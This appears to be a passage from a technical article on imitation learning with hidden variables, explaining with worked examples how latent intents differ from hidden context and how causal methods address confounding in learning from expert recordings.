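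Labels can also separate models that produce the same trajectories, but this takes more labels than naming the intents does. For the coin-tossing expert, we would need the intent at consecutive steps. If the labels match the actions and change half the time, the expert redraws its intent. If the label stays the same while the actions vary, the expert has an intent and ignores it. IDIL's accuracy with 20% of runs labelled combines both benefits, since the labels could both name the intents and correct the model.

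A label may also identify who made a recording, rather than what they did or wanted. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) shows how such labels help recover unrecorded actions. If we see a television change channel, we can't tell whether someone pressed a button or the set is faulty. But if the rate of channel changes differs between viewers, and viewers affect the television only through the remote control, the difference must come from how they use it.

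For example, suppose the channel changes 90% of the time when a viewer presses the button and at 5% of steps when nobody presses. One viewer never presses, one always does and a third presses at 30% of steps. The observed rates of channel changes are 5%, 90% and 30.5%. The learner can work out that the third viewer presses (0.305 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 30% of the time.

Schur proves a general version for a known number of actions, if their effects are distinguishable and the viewers' policies are diverse enough. The learner picks the least spread-out action effects that explain the data. With two actions, diverse enough means that in every state some viewer always takes the first action and another always takes the second. If we leave out the viewer who always presses, the learner wrongly infers that the button works 30.5% of the time and that the third viewer always presses it. As with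 intents, the actions come without names, and a few labelled actions can supply them.

### Asking the expert or changing the environment

If we question the expert, we can observe its answers as well as its actions. Suppose we ask the coin-tossing expert, just before each turn, which way it means to go. An expert who has already drawn the intent "go left" can answer correctly every time, while one who has yet to toss the coin will be right only half the time. So two models that give the same predictions for every turn can predict different answers. This assumes that the expert knows its intent and reports it honestly, and that the question doesn't prompt it to decide early.

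Changing the environment helps identify goals. Suppose the gym-goer maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known size, and an experimenter lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, for instance by making each run more likely to end after every step. A reward that fits the behaviour at 0.9 can differ from the true one by 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a reward that fits at 0.8 can differ by 0.8Ψ(s') − Ψ(s). A reward fits at both discount factors only if these two expressions are equal for all four steps.

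Let d be the difference in Φ between the gym and home, and e the difference in Ψ. Comparing two steps that start in the same place gives 0.9d = 0.8e, and comparing two that end in the same place gives d = e. Both equations hold only if d = e = 0, so the rewards can differ only by a constant added to all of them. The learner can now tell the person who enjoys the gym from the one who gets a prize for arriving. According to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of methods, the 2021 result by Cao and colleagues also determines a shared reward up to a constant, using known changes in dynamics or discount factors.

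The calculation works only if the person has the same goal before and after the change. Someone who hears that the gym may soon close might go today for a reason they didn't have yesterday, and the learner would then combine two different goals into one wrong reward. Also, no change to the environment can reveal an intent that never affects what the expert does.

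## When the hidden variable is a fact about the world

A learner can choose its own intent. If half the commuters in the recordings drive and half take the train, a learner that tosses a coin before leaving and sticks to the result behaves just like a member of that population. This doesn't work for hidden context, which is a fact about the environment that the expert knows but the learner doesn't see, and that may affect rewards or transitions. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. A self-driving car that learned from their recordings and guessed at random whether the road was icy could drive too fast on ice.

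### The two doors

Suppose one of two doors is unlocked, each equally likely. An expert who knows which one tries a single door and earns 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. The run then ends, so the occupancy measure is the probability of trying each door. The table compares this expert with someone who always picks the wrong door and someone who tosses a coin to choose.

| | Tries 1, and 1 is unlocked | Tries 1, and 2 is unlocked | Tries 2, and 1 is unlocked | Tries 2, and 2 is unlocked | ρ for doors 1 and 2 | Return |
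|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

Equal ρ(s,a) guarantees equal return only when the reward depends on nothing but the state and action. Here it also depends on the context c, so the general formula becomes

J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a,c} ρ(s,a,c) r(s,a,c),

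where the factor in front drops out if there is only one choice. Two policies are now sure to have the same return only if they have the same ρ(s,a,c).

For latent intents, adding the hidden variable to the table removed the ambiguity. Adding the context also separates the two experts here, but a learner that can't see the context can't match either of them. Its choice is independent of which door is unlocked, so its return is 1/2 whatever it does. A learner with an intent avoids this problem because it draws the intent itself and can make its actions depend on it.

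### Recordings that omit the context

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies an easier situation, in which the learner sees the context when it acts but the context is missing from the recordings, perhaps for privacy reasons. The learner therefore has to work out which action the expert took in which context.

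Suppose first that each context is as common in the recordings as it will be in use. Tennenholtz and colleagues collect all the deterministic policies that match the expert's ρ(s,a) into an "ambiguity set". For the two doors, this set contains "always right" and "always wrong". They prove that each policy in the set is optimal for a reward that equals 1 whenever the action agrees with that policy, so a learner that isn't given the reward can't rule out any of them. As a safeguard, they suggest picking a policy from the set at random for each run, which does at least as well on average as the worst member. For the doors, this gives a return of 1/2, no better than ignoring the recordings.

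When the contexts are not equally likely, ρ(s,a) can distinguish the good expert from the bad one. If door 1 is unlocked 70% of the time, the good expert tries it 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. "Always right" is then the only deterministic policy that matches the good expert's ρ(s,a).

This argument fails if the learner doesn't know how common each context was in the recordings. An expert who tries door 1 in 70% of runs may always be right, with door 1 unlocked 70% of the time, or always wrong, with door 1 unlocked 30% of the time. Tennenholtz and colleagues turn this into a theorem about "catastrophic" imitation, which has three conditions:

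- There are at least as many contexts as actions.
- The context does not affect the transitions.
- The learner knows neither the reward nor how often each context occurred in the recordings.

Two expert policies can then produce the same ρ(s,a) even though each is optimal under one reward and earns the lowest possible return under the other. To construct them, we give each action its own context. One policy takes action i in context i, and the other takes action i+1, wrapping around from the last action to the first. We can give both policies the same action frequencies by adjusting how common the contexts are. A reward of 1 for the first policy's choices then gives the second policy nothing, and vice versa.

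The construction also needs start states that don't depend on the context, since a sign above the unlocked door would reveal it. The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, not that every expert is ambiguous. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that every context the learner will meet also occurred in the recordings, so missing contexts don't cause the problem.

They also state that if the reward doesn't depend on the context, every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal, even after a shift in how common the contexts are. Without a shift this is correct, because equal ρ(s,a) then means equal return. With a shift it can fail. Suppose a courier can deliver a parcel on dry and wet days but stays at home when the road is closed. In the recordings, 10% of days are dry, 10% are wet and 80% have the road closed, so the courier delivers on 20% of days. When the learner takes over, the shares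 are 20%, 60% and 20%. A learner that delivers only on dry days matches the courier's ρ(s,a), but it delivers on 20% of days when it could deliver on 80%. Matching ρ(s,a) guarantees only the return the expert earned under the old conditions.

If the learner does receive the reward, the recordings can help it even after an unknown shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues reweight the recorded runs so that their frequencies match the learner's as closely as possible, and prove that this method converges to an optimal policy.

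### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Now suppose the learner can't see the context but gets many tries at the same two doors. It could try the wrong door first and still find the right one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how a learner that predicts the expert perfectly can still fail at this.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. If an expert who knows the contents opens box 1, an observer knows that the prize is there. A learner that imitates the expert without knowing the contents has to pick a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. In causal notation, if a is the choice of a box and c is the prize being in that box, then P(c|a) = 1 but P(c|do(a)) = 1/2, where do(a) means that something other than the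 prize's location determined the choice.

With repeated tries, the two ways of treating past actions lead to different beliefs about the context:

p_cond(c|h) ∝ p(c) Π_t π_E(a_t|s_t,c) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,c)

p_int(c|h) ∝ p(c) Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,c)

Here h is the history and π_E is the expert's policy. Both the conditional and the interventional policy average the expert's action probabilities over the contexts, weighted by a belief. The conditional policy uses the belief p_cond, and the interventional policy uses p_int. These beliefs differ only in the factor π_E, which makes the learner's past actions count as evidence about the context.

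Suppose the expert tries the unlocked door 90% of the time. After each try, a light shows green with probability 0.75 at the unlocked door and 0.25 at the other, and red otherwise. The learner tries door 1 first and sees red. The conditional policy gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 to door 1 being unlocked and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375 to door 2. The interventional policy leaves out the factors 0.9 and 0.1, so its weights are 0.125 and 0.375.

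| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in door 1 at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After trying door 1 and seeing red | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of trying door 1 again | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Belief after a second red at door 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each failure makes the conditional learner more confident in door 1, because it treats its own choice as stronger evidence than the red light. It may therefore keep choosing the wrong door indefinitely.

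Whether the learner can get stuck on the wrong door depends on how accurate the expert is. Suppose the expert is right with probability q, and the learner is almost certain of the wrong door. On average, each try of the light moves the learner's log-odds towards the truth by 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55, and the learner's own choice moves them away by (2q−1) × log(q/(1−q)). The two are equal at q = 0.75, where the expert's choices are exactly as reliable as the light. The learner eventually escapes from the wrong door if q is below 0.75, but can get stuck if q is higher.

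Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found similar sudden switches with five options, in 100 trials of 2,000 steps. In one setting, the conditional policy was right about a fifth of the time, the same as chance. The interventional policy matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. Vuorio and colleagues used ordinary behavioural cloning to train a network with memory on a similar problem, and it closely matched the conditional policy. More recordings wouldn't have helped, because the conditional policy correctly predicts what an expert with that history would do next.

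When the hidden variable is an intent, the conditional policy is the right one. The left-right expert with κ = 1 picks a side at random and keeps to it. A learner that happens to go left and treats this as evidence of a "left" intent will keep going left, as the expert would. If it treated its actions as interventions instead, it would learn nothing from them, because the environment responds in the same way to both intents, and it would pick a side at random again at every step.

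Ortega and colleagues allow their hidden parameter to include the expert's intention as well as the task. Their correction makes sense for an intention that the learner can't choose, such as the goal of a customer it is serving, but would be a mistake for one that the learner is free to adopt.

### When interaction is enough

A learner that acts in the environment during training can discover that its early guesses were wrong. Swamy and colleagues ask when this allows it to match the expert's average reward per step in the long run. They assume that the context stays fixed throughout each episode, and their guarantee needs three further conditions:

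- The history eventually contains enough information about the context to predict the rewards or values that depend on it.
- The learner can represent a policy that uses this information.
- Mistakes are recoverable, meaning that an expert who took over after any mistake would lose at most a limited amount, H.

The repeated doors meet these conditions. The learner can gradually work out the right door from the light, and it loses only one reward with each wrong try. It could never do so if the light were green half the time at both doors. If the first wrong try locked both doors, the learner would find out which door was right only after it could no longer open it.

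Matching observable frequencies can work here because how often the light is green depends on how often the learner tries the unlocked door. The expert sees green on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of tries, while a learner that chooses at random sees it on 50%. To reach 70%, the learner has to try the unlocked door 90% of the time, whichever door that is. The single-choice version has no light, so its ρ(s,a) contains no information about whether the choice was right.

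Swamy and colleagues prove that if the learner matches every relevant reward function to within ε, the long-run gap in average reward is at most ε. If it matches the expert's values instead, the bound is εH. Their bound for behavioural cloning sums the errors over the whole episode, including the early ones, and they prove that in some problems the gap is about that large even though the error at each step shrinks to zero.

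In one test, a simulated running robot had to reach a target speed that only the expert could see. Behavioural cloning performed worse when it was given the last five steps of history. DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation, did not decline sharply with the same history. This fits the theory, but access to an expert who can answer questions during training is a large advantage that many applications don't have.

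Ho and Ermon's adversarial method needs no such expert and should work in theory. Vuorio and colleagues tested a version with memory on three control tasks, where it did better than cloning on one and worse on the other two. It also failed on their five-option problem. They attribute this to the fact that a deterministic policy can always maximise the learned reward, even if the expert is random. The theoretical guarantee applies to a learner that has solved the matching problem, and training may not reach that solution.

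### What recordings alone can recover

Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the learner chooses a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of that recording doesn't show what would have happened after the learner's action. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the context may have been different.

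Vuorio and colleagues give a solution under strong assumptions. The context must stay fixed within each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long. They also assume recurrence: every recording visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

From each recording i, the learner can then estimate the transition probabilities P_i(s'|s,a) and the expert's policy π_i(a|s) in that recording's context. When it acts, it gives each recording a weight proportional to

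Π_t P_i(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),

which measures how well that recording's transitions explain what the learner has seen so far. It then averages the policies π_i with these weights. By the theorem, the result is exactly the interventional policy. The proof replaces the average over contexts with an average over recordings, which is valid because the recordings contain each context in the right proportion.

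The two-door example shows why recurrence matters. An expert who is right 90% of the time tries both doors, so each recording shows how often the light is green at each. A perfect expert teaches the learner less about the lights because it tries only the unlocked door. The learner then never sees what happens at a locked door and can't tell how likely a red light is there.

A learner that recovers the interventional policy may also still not match the expert. If the light carries no information, the theorem still applies, but the recovered policy can only choose between the doors at random. Even when the light is informative, a policy that deliberately explores may find the right door sooner.

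In practice, Vuorio and colleagues drop the recurrence assumption and let the learner explore. A network learns to infer the context from transitions in the learner's own runs, where the actions carry no evidence about it. The learner then uses this network to label the expert's recordings and clones the expert's actions for each inferred context. On the three control tasks, this method clearly outperformed ordinary cloning, matching DAgger on two and coming close to it on the third. The tests used an unlimited supply of expert recordings, so they don't show how well the method works with a small dataset.

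### Noise, measurements and proxies

Real contexts can change during a run, and some hidden variables are unknown even to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both cases. It treats the problems studied by Swamy and colleagues and by Vuorio and colleagues as special cases with no hidden noise, and its bound on the imitation gap applies to both problems.

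*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) uses the same division between what the expert sees and what it doesn't. Memory can help the learner infer what the expert knew, but noise can create misleading correlations. Shao handles these correlations with conditional moment restrictions, equations that require a model's errors to average to zero given certain observed variables.

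Economists use this type of equation with instrumental variables. In Shao's example, holidays raise both the price of plane tickets and the number sold, so a learner might conclude that high prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect sales only through the ticket price, so the learner can use changes in fuel costs to estimate the true effect of price.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) relies on proxies, observed variables that carry indirect information about the hidden one. Suppose a doctor gives extra treatment exactly when a patient's illness is severe. The learner sees the patient's blood pressure now, the blood pressure an hour ago, and an unreliable test for severity. The method estimates how often the doctor would treat if we set everyone's current blood pressure to low without changing how ill they are.

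Among patients whose pressure is low now, suppose the recordings look like this:

| Pressure an hour ago | Positive tests | Doctor treats |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 90% |
| Normal | 50% | 50% |

In the whole population, 38% of tests are positive. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 on the two rows reproduce this rate, since −0.5 × 74% + 1.5 × 50% = 38%. The same weights give a treatment rate of −0.5 × 90% + 1.5 × 50% = 30%. The learner can calculate this without knowing how often the test is positive for severe and mild cases. If those rates are 80% and 20%, then 30% of the population is severely ill, so the calculated treatment rate is correct.

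The general formula does the same calculation with matrices. It requires each proxy to have at least as many values as the hidden variable, and the test results to vary enough with the earlier state. The test result must depend only on the severity, and the earlier blood pressure may affect the treatment only through the current pressure and the severity.

The method recovers a policy that differs from the expert's. Bo and Ghassami choose the most common action in the hypothetical population, which here means leaving everyone with low pressure untreated. But most patients who actually have low pressure are severely ill, so a learner that cloned the doctor would agree with the doctor more often. The causal policy has the advantage only if the link between blood pressure and severity changes, for instance in a hospital where a common drug lowers everyone's pressure.

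Bo and Ghassami tested the method on intensive-care records after introducing changes of this kind, and it made fewer errors than cloning. The patients' measurements were real, but the records didn't include treatment decisions, so a simulated expert made them. The test is evidence that the method is robust to those changes, but it doesn't measure how well the method would imitate real doctors.

A learner can sometimes tell in advance whether cloning can match the expert's performance. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) give a complete graphical condition for this, based on a diagram of which variables affect which, including the hidden ones. If the learner also knows something about the form of the reward, an extension based on inverse reinforcement learning can outperform the expert. Both results depend on having the right diagram.

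### Telling context from intent

A hidden variable is an intent if changing it, while the state and action stay fixed, affects neither what happens next nor the score by which we judge the learner. In that case the learner can draw its own value. Otherwise the variable is hidden context, and the learner has to find out its value.

By this test, a truck driver's wish to finish early is an intent, and ice on the road is context. A taxi passenger's destination is the passenger's intent, but it is context for the driver because it determines which trips count as successful. Some problems contain neither hidden intent nor hidden context. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) assumes that the learner observes everything that affects the expert's actions, mixed with irrelevant details such as background scenery, so the learner has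 to ignore those details rather than infer a hidden variable.

Recordings can sometimes reveal hidden context. With the expert who is right 90% of the time, the light is green on 74% of tries at door 1 if the previous try was also at door 1, but on only 50% if it was at door 2. An intent can't cause this difference, because the environment's response depends only on the current state and action, so the recorded state must be missing something about the environment.

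This check can't detect a context that affects only the reward. Suppose we remove the light and let a perfect expert try the doors repeatedly. Half the recordings show door 1 every time and half show door 2 every time, exactly like the recordings of the left-right expert with κ = 1. A learner that picks a side at random and keeps to it imitates the left-right expert perfectly, but at the doors it earns half as much as the expert on average. More recordings of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, but an experimenter could by making some experts go the other way and checking whether they earn less.
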